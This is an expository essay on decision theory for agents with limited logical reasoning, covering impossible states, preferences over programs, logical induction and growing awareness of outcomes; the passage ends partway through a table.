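In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had been concerned about discrimination as a philosophy student. They then asked subjects how likely various statements about her were, and 85% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller".

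No set of consistent states can represent a ranking of "teller and feminist" above "teller", because Linda is a teller in every state in which she is both a teller and a feminist. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (Piermont and Zuazo-Garin, 2022) points out that we need to add a state in which "teller and feminist" is true and "teller" is not true. This description leaves open whether "feminist" is true in that state.

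The choices are consistent with either answer. Suppose three tickets each pay $1 if a statement about Linda is true, and a subject values the ticket for "feminist" at 50 cents, the one for "teller and feminist" at 25 cents, and the one for "teller" at 12.5 cents. The table gives two models of the subject, listing each state's probability and the statements that are true in it.

| | First model | Second model |
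|---|---|---|
| State 1 | "feminist" (1/2) | "feminist" (1/4) |
| State 2 | "teller and feminist" (1/4) | "teller and feminist", "feminist" (1/4) |
| State 3 | "teller" (1/8) | "teller" (1/8) |
| State 4 | none of them (1/8) | none of them (3/8) |

Both models give the same three prices, but she makes a different mistake in each. In the first, she takes "teller" to mean "teller but not feminist" and "feminist" to mean "feminist but not teller", a misreading people could easily make. In the second, she sees that "teller and feminist" implies "feminist" but doesn't see that it implies "teller", which is a stranger mistake.

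A fourth ticket, which pays $1 if "feminist" is true or "teller and feminist" is true, would distinguish the two models. In the first model, it is worth 75 cents to her. In the second, it is worth 50 cents, the same as the ticket on "feminist" alone, because she sees that the extra way of winning adds nothing. In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's general test, an agent perceives that one statement implies another if it would pay nothing extra for a bet on the second to also win when the first is true.

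The experiment, like many in economics, didn't include tickets like the fourth. The omission matters because, as Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove, bets on one statement at a time can never show that a subject's logic is at fault if she values logically equivalent statements alike. We can always suppose instead that she reasons perfectly but assigns likelihoods that break the laws of probability, for instance by giving a larger set of states a lower number.

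An agent can also miss an implication because it misunderstands an option, rather than because its logic fails. Someone who would rather bet that the water is above 150 degrees Celsius than that it is boiling may be thinking in Fahrenheit.

Options with more than one prize cause a further difficulty. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three states. It takes P to be true in the first two and "not P" to be true in the last two, without noticing that P and "not P" exclude each other. An option pays $2 if P and $3 if not P. The middle state doesn't determine which prize the agent gets, so the option is worth somewhere between $2.33 and $2.67.

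Piermont and Zuazo-Garin offer two rules for such cases. Under the first, the agent prefers one option to another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest, so the agent has no preference between this option and a sure $2.50. An agent following this rule can have a preferential gap between two sums of money only because it has overlooked a contradiction. The second rule makes the preferences complete again by comparing only the lowest values, which makes the agent a pessimist.

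### Taking the states from the preferences

It might seem simplest to give the agent every impossible state in advance and leave the rest of Savage's theory alone. Lipman has three objections:

- The agent would have to rank far more acts. If it can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2, we need at least 100,000 states where there was really only one, and the agent must rank every way of attaching money to them. That is an odd way to model someone with limited powers of reasoning.
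- Some of the states would be very peculiar. An agent who understands multiplication might still fail to notice that a formula comes to 200 × 1, and we would then need a state in which multiplication works as usual but 200 × 1 isn't 200.
- Savage's proof relies on the agent's preferences on learning that any given event has occurred. Nobody can expect sensible preferences from an agent who learns that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

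Lipman therefore keeps the possible states and the usual acts, and studies how the agent's preferences depend on the information it receives. He treats pieces of information as sentences, so two logically equivalent sentences can affect the agent differently, and he uses only consistent sets of sentences. He then derives the impossible states from these preferences. If the woman with the box takes the $100, the representation has to include a state in which the box is empty. We add that state because of her choice, so we don't need to justify it separately.

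On this approach, the impossible states, like utilities, are part of a description of what the agent chooses. Lipman thinks this also answers a common complaint about models of limited reasoning, that they give the agent an even harder problem than the one it couldn't solve. The agent doesn't have to use these states to solve anything, because they only represent whatever it manages to do.

### Preferences over programs

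Lipman still assumes that we know the truly possible states and the outcomes. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) derives both from preferences over simple computer programs.

The programs are built from tests and actions. A test is a statement such as "the economy will be strong next year", and an action is something like buying 100 shares. If *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are actions or programs, then "if *t* then *a*, else *b*" is a program. The agent also has a theory, which is a set of statements it takes for granted.

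With *n* basic tests, there are 2^*n* ways to mark the tests true or false. Blume and colleagues call these combinations atoms and keep those consistent with the agent's theory. Once we know which atom is true, each program specifies a single action.

Their main axiom, cancellation, concerns two lists of programs of the same length, *a*₁ to *aₙ* and *b*₁ to *bₙ*. Suppose that in every atom the two lists lead to the same actions, each the same number of times, though perhaps in a different order. Then if the agent finds *aᵢ* at least as good as *bᵢ* for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1, it must find *bₙ* at least as good as *aₙ*. Both lists offer the same actions overall, so the first list can't be better in some pairs without being worse in another.

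Suppose a tourist can go to the museum or the beach, and the only test is whether it rains. There are four programs, which she ranks in this order, best first:

| Program | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | museum | museum |
| 2 | museum | beach |
| 3 | beach | museum |
| 4 | beach | beach |

Programs 1 and 4 form the first list, and programs 2 and 3 form the second. Each list contains one museum and one beach if it rains, and the same if it stays dry. The tourist prefers 1 to 2, so by cancellation she must find 3 at least as good as 4, and she does. Here the axiom prevents her plans for a wet day from affecting which place she prefers on a dry one. Other lists give other conditions. Comparing *a*, *b*, *c* with *b*, *c*, *a*, for example, shows that her preferences must be transitive.

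Let the states be rain, with probability *p*, and no rain, and let the museum have a utility of 1 and the beach 0. The programs then have expected utilities of 1, *p*, 1 − *p* and 0, which match her ranking for any *p* above 1/2.

But this probability depends on our choice of outcomes, as with the merchant who bet in crowns. If the museum is worth 20 on a wet day and 1 on a dry one, a 1/10 chance of rain gives the same ranking, with values of 2.9, 2, 0.9 and 0. Blume and colleagues accept this, and think it makes sense to explain such choices by beliefs and desires only if something outside their theorem justifies the outcomes we chose.

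According to the theorem, a complete ranking of programs satisfies cancellation exactly when there are states, outcomes, a probability and a utility function for which the agent prefers programs with higher expected utility. The atoms can serve as the states. If the ranking is incomplete, a stronger form of cancellation gives a set of pairs, each with a probability and a utility function, similar to the set that represents Petersen's agents. So the theorem requires neither a world fixed in advance nor complete preferences.

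### The agent's own theory

The case of the woman with the box is no longer a problem. Her theory doesn't settle the test "the digit is even", so the test is false in some atom. "If the digit is even then $150, else nothing" and "$150" are therefore different programs, and she can rank $100 between them.

Patients choosing a treatment may be in a similar position. In a 1982 experiment, McNeil and colleagues described two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through it, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. For radiation, the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Among subjects who read these numbers, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the same results as numbers of deaths.

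Blume and colleagues treat "90 out of 100 live" and "10 out of 100 die" as separate tests. If an agent's theory includes the fact that each implies the other, the agent must make the same choice whether the outcomes are described as survival or death, because cancellation requires indifference between programs that are equivalent given the theory. If the theory omits that fact, the agent can choose surgery under one description and radiation under the other and still maximize expected utility.

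This agent still has to recognize every truth of propositional logic. For example, one prize might be for "*t*₁ and *t*₂ are both true, or *t*₃ is", and an equal prize for "it is not the case that *t*₁ and *t*₃ are both false or that *t*₂ and *t*₃ are both false". The agent has to recognize that the two conditions are equivalent, though few people would see it at a glance. Finding out whether a test is consistent with a theory is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

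Blume and colleagues therefore also consider states that mark the tests true or false in any way, even if *t* and "not *t*" both come out true. They limit the agent to a finite list of tests, and their theorems still hold with almost the same proofs. Adding statements to the agent's theory can't rule out all of these impossible states, because one of them makes every statement true and so fits any theory. So they also let the theory include rules, such as that no state makes both a statement and its negation true.

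### Actions that leave something open

In the tourist's programs, going to the museum is a basic action with no internal structure. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, instead describe actions in the same language as the tests. The action do(φ) makes the statement φ true, where φ might be "the minimum wage is $15". But do(φ) does not specify what else will change, such as whether prices rise.

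They fill in the rest with an idea from Robert Stalnaker's work on counterfactuals. In any state, do(φ) leads to the closest state in which φ is true. Which state is closest depends on the agent, and we can infer it from the agent's preferences. Suppose wages are now low and prices are stable. An official prefers a higher wage with stable prices to a higher wage with rising prices, but she is indifferent between simply raising the wage and raising it along with prices. So for her, the higher-wage state with rising prices is closer to the current state than the one with stable prices.

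The theorem applies to complete preferences that satisfy cancellation and three further axioms:

- Making a statement true only where it is already true is exactly as good as doing nothing.
- If a description covers several more specific ones, then from any given starting point, carrying it out is exactly as good as carrying out a particular one of them. The same one also settles any narrower description that still covers it.
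- Closeness is transitive.

Such an agent acts as if it first made each description definite and then maximized expected utility. The second axiom is strong. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent that prefers A to B ranks "A or B" strictly between them, but this axiom requires making "A or B" true to be exactly as good as making one of them true. If the official thought prices were as likely to rise as to stay stable, she would presumably rank a plain wage increase between a wage increase with rising prices and one with stable prices, which the axiom forbids. To keep the axiom, we would have to add a statement to her language that settled what prices would do.

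The axiom also applies when a description covers only one other description and the two are logically equivalent. The agent must then be indifferent between the two actions. So Bjorndahl and Halpern's agent can be unsure what its actions involve, but it must recognize every logical equivalence between their descriptions.

The theorem also requires, as a structural condition, that the agent have preferences about making true each complete description its language allows, and each "or" of two such descriptions, whether or not it could make them true.

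Its probabilities are even less definite than the tourist's. In the proof, an outcome records the state before the action as well as the state after it, so we can choose any probabilities that give every atom a positive chance and adjust the utilities of the outcomes that follow each starting point to compensate. The official's preferences therefore don't show how likely she thinks any starting point is.

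### What a derived world can tell us

Expected utility theory therefore does not require a world given in advance or an agent that knows all of logic. But the world we derive is part of our model of the agent, and the agent may not think in those terms.

Blume and colleagues give the example of an investor who prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Alphabet, and the shares to nothing. Suppose that $50,000 and nothing are the only outcomes, and that her language has no tests. To represent her we need at least two states, one in which the shares are as good as $50,000 and one in which they are worthless. We might call these "Alphabet is a good investment" and "Alphabet is a bad investment", but she can't express either thought. Another investor with the same preferences may consider whether Alphabet is a good investment, and the same representation fits her. We therefore can't use the shared representation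 to predict how each of them would respond to an analyst's report on Alphabet.

The freedom to choose states also makes a representation easier to find. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski about finite decision problems. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, we can embed the problem in a larger one where the agent maximizes expected utility. This is close to the objection that every behaviour maximizes something, except that here we adjust the states to fit the agent.

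Cancellation still rules out cycles, however we choose the states. An agent who pays to trade around a cycle of programs can tell without any logic that it is back to the first one. But if the last program is written differently and is only equivalent to the first, the agent may think it has paid for something new. Similarly, a bookmaker could sell the person judging Linda the ticket on "teller and feminist" for 25 cents and buy the one on "teller" from her for 12.5 cents. She is sure to lose money, but she doesn't see it.

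The argument from avoidable loss therefore gives an agent a reason to change only where it can recognize the loss, which depends on its theory. A better reasoner will notice more equivalences, so its choices will be closer to those of Savage's agent. But we can't predict which choices it will avoid without knowing which equivalences it has noticed, and we can't learn that from the coherence argument.

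Blume and colleagues suggest working backward from people's choices to what they take for granted, by assuming that they maximize expected utility. If a patient chooses surgery when reading about survivors and radiation when reading about deaths, an experimenter would conclude that her theory of the world doesn't connect the two descriptions. The experimenter can't then also count her choices as evidence against expected utility theory.

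## Preferences about mathematical facts and structures

The woman with the closed box cared about a digit of pi only because she would win $150 if it was even. But people can also care about mathematical facts for their own sake. A mathematician who has spent thirty years on a conjecture may badly want it to be true. And if the universe works like a computer program, as some writers on decision theory suppose, then every preference anyone has had is about what a program does when it runs.

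### Outcomes as the histories of programs

Wei Dai worked out a theory along these lines in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 online forum post. His agent is a program, S, that receives an input containing all its memories and observations and returns an output. Any program that calls S, or something logically equivalent to S, as a subroutine runs differently depending on that output. The agent's preferences are about how these programs run, so an outcome is an execution history, a complete record of what a program does.

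If the physical universe is a program that contains S, the agent can pursue ordinary goals in this way. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so Dai gives it a list of programs, and an outcome becomes a list of histories, one for each program. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, we can represent its preferences with a probability for each program and a utility function for its histories.

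How much an agent values an event in one universe sometimes depends on what happens in the others. Suppose a composer wants her symphony performed in at least one of two universes and doesn't care about a second performance. A performance in one universe is worth a lot to her if there is none in the other, and nothing if there is one, so we can't value the two universes separately and add up the results. Dai therefore allows utility functions that apply to the whole list of what happens in each universe. He says such a function can always represent the agent's preferences, but this assumes that those preferences are complete.

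One of Dai's examples replaces chance with a collection of program runs. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The program takes a number that fixes the order of the balls, so nothing is random. The agent wants the highest average score over all 3,628,800 possible orders. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so if the first two balls are red, it says 5/10, then 4/9, then 3/8. A person who updated her beliefs after each draw would state the same probabilities, but Dai's agent only works out which outputs give the best average.

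With larger programs, the agent usually can't work out what its output will lead to. Dai assumes it has a "mathematical intuition" that gives probabilities to the possible lists of histories for each output it might return. The agent then returns the output with the highest expected utility. He notes that this assumes expected utility is the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty, and adds: "Consider it a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved." In March 2026, Dai wrote that as far as he knew the problem was still open. He also recalled that the theory had come partly from asking what happens if we drop the independence axiom, so he already had reasons to doubt the rule when he used it.

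In the most general version, the agent has preferences about all mathematical structures. Dai suggests giving it a utility function on sentences of set theory. The agent could influence only the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its own output, and only where it could prove or guess something about them.

### Utility as one fixed number

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the same discussions, takes an approach that doesn't need a list of possible histories. He builds on Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), which describes a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. A program called agent() returns a number that stands for an action. Another program, world(), calls agent() and returns a utility. In one example, based on a well-known puzzle about a predictor, world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if agent() returns 2.

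Neither program takes any input, so its code alone determines its output, as *Controlling Constant Programs* points out. The agent's utility is therefore a fixed number, and the agent may seem to have nothing left to decide.

But the agent doesn't know what number world() returns. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000". When its time runs out, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest number. In the example it returns 1, which makes world() return 1,000,000.

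This works only if the agent doesn't first find out what it will do. Suppose it could prove that it will take action 2. It could then also prove "if agent() = 1, then world() = 5,000,000", because a false premise implies anything. This vacuous statement would lead it to take action 1, contradicting the first proof. An agent whose reasoning is consistent therefore can't prove in advance which action it will take. In *notion of preference in ambient control*, Nesov concludes that the agent must work with definitions of its action and its outcome without knowing the value of either.

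Nesov then drops the requirement that a program define the outcome. Utility can be any quantity that a set of axioms defines, for instance within set theory, and he calls these axioms the agent's preference. He derives the utility function F from the axioms and the agent's own code. The agent must be able to prove that F applied to its actual action equals its actual utility, and to prove a definite value of F for every other possible action. Two such functions can't disagree about a possible action, because the agent could then prove a contradiction from the assumption that it took that action.

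Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a utility function from preferences, whereas Nesov starts from a definition of utility. His agent never compares lotteries, so completeness and independence don't apply to it. It also fails the condition that an agent recognize when two descriptions name the same outcome. Because such an agent has limited time to search for proofs, two agents whose axioms define utility as the same number could still act differently if one definition is easier to reason about.

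### Lotteries over what can't be otherwise

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs lotteries, which makes it hard to use in place of Dai's placeholder with the histories of programs as outcomes. In a lottery between holidays in Cardiff and Amsterdam, each holiday has a real chance of happening, but a program without input has only one history. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), a more formal statement of Dai's theory, describes the histories on the agent's list as those a program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know", so any chances given to them reflect only ignorance of what the program will do.

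The theorem also requires every probabilistic mixture of any two outcomes. We could toss a coin to decide which of two programs to run, but we can't give a particular program a 30% chance of halting. The agent has to imagine this lottery, just as Savage's agent has to imagine a miserable wet stroll on a dry day. But the outcomes in Savage's impossible acts could each happen, whereas one of the two outcomes here is impossible, and the agent doesn't know which.

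Jeffrey's theory has trouble with this too, because its domain excludes the contradiction. As far as the mathematician knows, she could learn either "the conjecture is true" or "the conjecture is false", and she cares strongly which. If a proof exists either way, one of these propositions is a contradiction given the axioms she accepts, so she would have to settle the conjecture before she could specify her domain.

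The lotteries also change as the agent thinks. An agent that gives a program a 30% chance of halting may be certain five minutes later that the program halts, without having observed anything. The axioms concern preferences at one moment and assume that the agent has finished thinking. They don't specify which probabilities the agent should start with or how it should revise them as it thinks.

### Betting against a better calculator

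Dutch books do not seem to fill this gap, because a bookmaker can profit just by knowing more mathematics than the agent. Suppose someone looks at the number 8,051 for a few seconds and decides that it is as likely as not to be prime. A bookmaker with a calculator has found that it is 83 × 97. He sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if 8,051 is prime, and she loses 50 cents in every consistent world. If the number had been prime, he would have bought the same ticket from her and made 50 cents.

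He can do this to anyone who is unsure. If her confidence is *p*, he makes *p* dollars when the statement is false and 1 − *p* dollars when it is true. She is safe only if she is certain of every truth that any bookmaker might know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) attributes this point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. By this standard, everyone who isn't logically omniscient is irrational.

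That seems too harsh. The bookmaker who sold two tickets on rain could profit without knowing anything about the weather, because the prices themselves were flawed. The bookmaker with the calculator wins because he knows more than the bettor, like someone who bets on a horse race after seeing the result. That she loses "whatever happens" means only that she loses in every consistent world, and she can't tell which worlds are consistent.

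The factors of 8,051 followed from what she already knew, unlike the winner of a race. The factors of a product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes also follow from what she knows, but no known method would give her those factors in her lifetime.

Still, some losses on logical facts show bad reasoning. She might overpay for bets on "prime" and "not prime" together, as with the rain. Or she might give every large even number a 50% chance of being prime, which a bookmaker could exploit just by noticing that they are all divisible by two. A reasonable standard would count losses like these as bad reasoning without requiring her to out-calculate everybody. Garrabrant and colleagues say that Ian Hacking called for a weaker standard in 1967, and that Eells later did too.

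No program could meet the strict standard, however long it ran. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982 giving every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so that only other matters are uncertain. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. A sentence of arithmetic would be true exactly when its probability was 1, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

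Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and proposed asking only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the arithmetic that made the language useful for science. They instead try requiring certainty only about what the axioms can prove. Formulas can define some of these probabilities, but programs still can't compute them.

No program can estimate every such probability to within 1/4. Suppose one could. Then we could write a program Q that computes the estimate for the sentence "Q outputs 1", and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If Q outputs 1, a record of the run proves the sentence, so its probability is 1, the estimate is at least 3/4, and Q would have output 0 instead. If Q outputs 0, the record disproves the sentence, so its probability is 0, the estimate is at most 1/4, and Q would have output 1 instead.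 A computable agent can only get closer to such probabilities over time.

### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent that does this in their theory of logical induction. They keep the Dutch book argument but allow only bookmakers with limited computing power, and ask whether those bookmakers can go on winning forever. Levine (2026) still presents logical induction as one answer to the problem.

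The theory treats the agent's beliefs as prices in a market. Each day, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language. One share of a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means the agent gives the sentence a probability of 75%. A program must be able to compute these prices.

A list of proved sentences grows from day to day. On day *n* it might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. We can call a world open on day *n* if it makes every sentence on the list true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". An open world may contain hidden contradictions. For the woman with the closed box, the digit is odd in some open worlds until the statement that it is even is proved and added to the list. Blume and colleagues similarly keep a state for each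 possibility that an agent's own theory doesn't exclude.

Traders then bet against the agent. A trader is a procedure that uses all the prices so far to determine how many shares of which sentences to buy and sell that day. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose a share of some sentence costs 50 cents, and a share of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that ...", costs 60 cents. One of the traders in *Logical Induction* exploits gaps like this, trading a number of shares equal to the gap in dollars. Here it buys a tenth of a share of the sentence for 5 cents and sells a tenth of a share of the double negation for 6 cents. The payoffs cancel out in every open world, so the trader makes a cent without risk.

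To define exploitation, we add up what a trader owns at the end of each day, valuing its shares as if a given open world were the real one:

worth(*n*, W) = cash received − cash paid + Σ (shares of φ held) × W(φ).

The sum runs over all sentences φ that the trader has traded, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 otherwise. A trader exploits the agent if these numbers, taken over all days *n* and all worlds W open on day *n*, have a lower bound but no upper bound. That is, the trader never risks more than some fixed amount, and its possible winnings have no limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

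If the price gap between the sentence and its double negation stayed at 10 cents, the trader would gain a cent every day without limit, so a logical inductor can't have such prices. But if the gap halves every day, each day's profit is a quarter of the previous day's, and the trader never makes more than about 1.3 cents in total. A logical inductor can have these prices, so it may go on making mistakes forever as long as they shrink fast enough.

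The bookmaker with the calculator can trade in this market too, since a trader's code can include the factors of 8,051. But it can earn only a limited amount from this one fact before the proof reaches the list and the price adjusts, so to exploit the agent, a trader needs a method that keeps finding mispriced sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist and give a program for one. The main difficulty is that prices and trades depend on each other. For example, one sentence might be "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it, but at 60 cents it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the agent without a safe price. The theory therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that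 there is always a price between those at which the trader buys and sells where it does neither.

The program looks for such prices every day. It combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, so the program needs more computing power than any single trader. A logical inductor is therefore safe only from opponents with less computing power than it has.

### What an inductor gets right, and when

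Over time, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability. The prices of provable sentences approach $1, and those of disprovable sentences approach $0. An inductor also learns patterns before anyone finds the proofs. If a fast program can list infinitely many theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if its proof is far too long to have been found by then. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a given late digit being 7.

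All of this follows from one requirement, that no efficient trader exploits the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues take that as evidence that the requirement captures part of good reasoning about logic. Yudkowsky argues similarly for expected utility, tracing many desirable properties back to one rule, but here the proofs do connect the rule with a kind of loss.

But the theory guarantees nothing on any particular day. We can replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with any numbers we like, and it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount in that time. The woman with the closed box has one minute to think about one digit, and she can't use the theory to work out what the box is worth. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also criticizes the theory for giving no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner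 needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Some sentences never get the right price, such as the claim that the usual axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction. Nearly everyone believes this claim, but Kurt Gödel proved that if it is true, those axioms can't prove it. Neither the claim nor its negation ever appears on the list of proved sentences, so the list never rules out the worlds where the claim is true or the worlds where it is false.

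Suppose the claim's price settles at 30 cents. A trader that buys a share every day gains 70 cents a day in the worlds where the claim is true and loses 30 cents a day in those where it is false. Because the trader's possible losses have no limit, it doesn't count as exploiting the agent, and the price can stay at 30 cents even though the claim is true.

The price can't fall to 0, however. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price dropped below 50 cents, another when it dropped below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its possible winnings would be unlimited. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from rising to $1. The price of an undecidable sentence has to end up somewhere between 0 and $1, but the requirement doesn't determine where.

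This happens even if the agent has checked every instance of the claim. It can confirm that no proof of up to a thousand characters leads to a contradiction, then no proof of up to a million, yet never become certain about all proofs. Gaifman thought that a good reasoner's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as it sees more and more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can meet this requirement and also have consistent beliefs in the limit. Demski compares the agent that forever puts off pressing its button to someone who believes in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number; neither belief ever leads to a contradiction.

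### Uncertain about one's own utility

Logical induction can also estimate quantities. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that some formula defines, such as the 10,000th digit of pi divided by 10. To estimate X on day *n*, the agent averages its prices for *n* sentences:

E(X) = [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/*n*) + ... + P(X > (*n* − 1)/*n*)] / *n*.

With ten sentences and an agent that considers all ten digits equally likely, the prices are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0. The estimate is their average, 0.45, which corresponds to an average digit of 4.5. These estimates obey the usual rules of averaging only in the limit. On a given day, the estimate for X + Y may differ from the sum of the estimates for X and Y.

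In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski proposes treating utility as an uncertain quantity, like the digit, and having the agent revise its estimate as it thinks. This fits Nesov's idea well, because axioms can define the quantity even if the agent never calculates it.

If a trader can exploit this agent, the agent's estimates are flawed. But its utility function comes from a definition, and no trader can show that the function is wrong or that the agent ought to have one at all. The traders' profits are in dollars, which the theory assumes are worth having. As with ordinary Dutch books, an agent could avoid exploitation and still have cyclic preferences, here among program histories.

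It can also be impossible to tell whether the agent has lost anything. If an agent cares about an undecidable sentence for its own sake, as the mathematician cares about her conjecture, no proof will ever show whether it got what it wanted, and no bookmaker can settle a bet on the sentence. So the argument from avoidable loss applies best to an agent that cares about facts it can eventually check.

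### Can the argument cover preferences too?

In 2017, Demski hoped to extend the argument to preferences. He was dissatisfied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes probabilities and the Dutch book argument assumes something like expected utility, so each half of the theory relies on the other. He wanted a broader family of traps, covering both bets and trades, that would justify both halves together.

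Demski expected these traps to support most of the axioms that philosophers consider rational requirements, but not the structural axioms. One could then ask what preferences an agent that avoided all the traps would have. He thought a probability function and a utility function might not be able to represent them, and that something more complicated might take their place. The last step would be to weaken the traps, as logical induction had weakened the Dutch book, to get a theory of decisions for agents that are uncertain about logic.

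One of the developers of logical induction replied with two doubts. The first was that there was little reason to expect new traps to produce a new theory of decisions, since thinking about Dutch books had not led to logical induction and people noticed the connection only afterwards. The critic didn't entirely stand behind this point. Demski answered that an explanation found after the fact can still lead to further discoveries, and gave an example from machine learning.

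The critic's other doubt was more serious. Logical uncertainty is roughly what happens to probability theory when a reasoner has limited computing power, so it made sense to limit the bookmaker's computing power too. But the hard problem about decisions is that the agent is part of the world it is trying to influence, and the critic didn't think limited resources caused this problem. If Demski's programme succeeded, we would know how to have preferences about worlds that contain us, but that still seemed far from knowing how to act in them.

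The example of Nesov's agent suggests that the critic was right about this. The agent must choose without being able to prove what it will do, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because an agent that could prove its own action in advance could prove anything about the alternatives. Bookmakers can pressure an agent to improve its estimate of a number that is the same whatever it does, but they help less when the number depends on the choice the agent is trying to make.

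Demski replied that he wasn't aiming to solve that problem. He mainly hoped for a theory of decisions under logical uncertainty in which an agent's plans stay consistent over time, without anyone having to decide how long the agent should think before it acts. Another participant supported the project for nearly the opposite reason. This participant suspected that money-pump arguments fail for agents inside their world, because the arguments assume unlimited computation and a view of the world from outside, and thought that examining the arguments closely might show which concepts should replace the utility function.

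Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, starts from decisions instead of beliefs. His agents face a series of decision problems, including bets on digits of pi, and aren't logically omniscient. Roughly, he requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

Suppose the woman got a new box every day, with a payout that depended on a different remote digit of pi, and could always take $100 instead. A hypothesis that predicted $150 from every box would be too high about half the time. One that predicted $100 for taking the money would always be right, so she would learn to take the money unless she found a way to predict the digits.

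Oesterheld's theory needs no lotteries over impossible outcomes and applies directly to what an agent does. But his agents, like the farmer choosing between rice and millet, receive their rewards as numbers from the start. The theory is about how to pursue those rewards with limited computing power, so it can't show that an agent without a utility function needs one.

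## Agents that discover new possibilities or replace their concepts

The third condition, that the list of outcomes doesn't change, assumes that no agent is like the diner who hears about an unfamiliar kind of dish. Her old ranking doesn't cover the new dish. Her problem differs from that of someone who can't work out a digit of pi but at least knows that the digit is either even or odd.

An agent's list can change in at least four ways:

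- Learning: The diner hears that the trout is finished and crosses it off.
- Refinement: She ranked "fish soup" as one dish, and then it occurs to her that it might or might not contain cream.
- Expansion: The waiter describes a dish that doesn't fall under anything on her list.
- Replacement: A physician who ranked treatments by how well they balanced the patient's four humours starts to think in terms of cells and germs instead. "Balanced humours" has no counterpart on his new list.

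Of these, expected utility theory has a standard account only of learning.

### Impossible or unheard of

An unfamiliar possibility is different from one that the agent gave a probability of zero. French doctors in Panama once stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors could have described a world in which bowls of water led to fever, but they didn't believe it was possible. Columbus, in contrast, could think about drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not about finding a continent he had never conceived of. Both examples come from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010).

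Bets can distinguish someone who gives an event zero probability from someone who has never conceived of it. The first person will pay nothing for a ticket that wins $1 if the event happens, but up to $1 for a ticket that wins $1 if it doesn't. The second attaches no value to either ticket. In *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper (2022) mentions using this test in earlier work, where an agent is unaware of an event if neither the event nor its negation affects the agent's choices.

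Conditionalization can't help in either case. When an agent learns something it thought was possible, any event it gave a probability of zero stays at zero. An unconceived event has no probability to update, and if the agent's other probabilities already add up to 100%, none is left for the new event.

### Keeping the old proportions

Karni and Vierø start their solution by building the states out of acts and outcomes. Suppose a patient can take either of two drugs, and each will either cure her or not. A state specifies what each drug would do, so there are four states. If she hears that either drug might damage her liver, each drug has three possible results and there are nine states. If she instead hears about a third drug, there are eight, because each of the original four splits according to whether the new drug would work.

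They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility before and after the discovery, and add axioms to connect its earlier and later preferences. One requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old outcomes as it did before. Another, awareness consistency, applies when the agent discovers new outcomes. If two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent must rank them as it did before the discovery.

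To see what this implies, suppose the patient has the probabilities in the middle column of this table and values each extra dollar equally.

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs cure | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Only the first cures | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Only the second cures | 0.20 | 0.16 |
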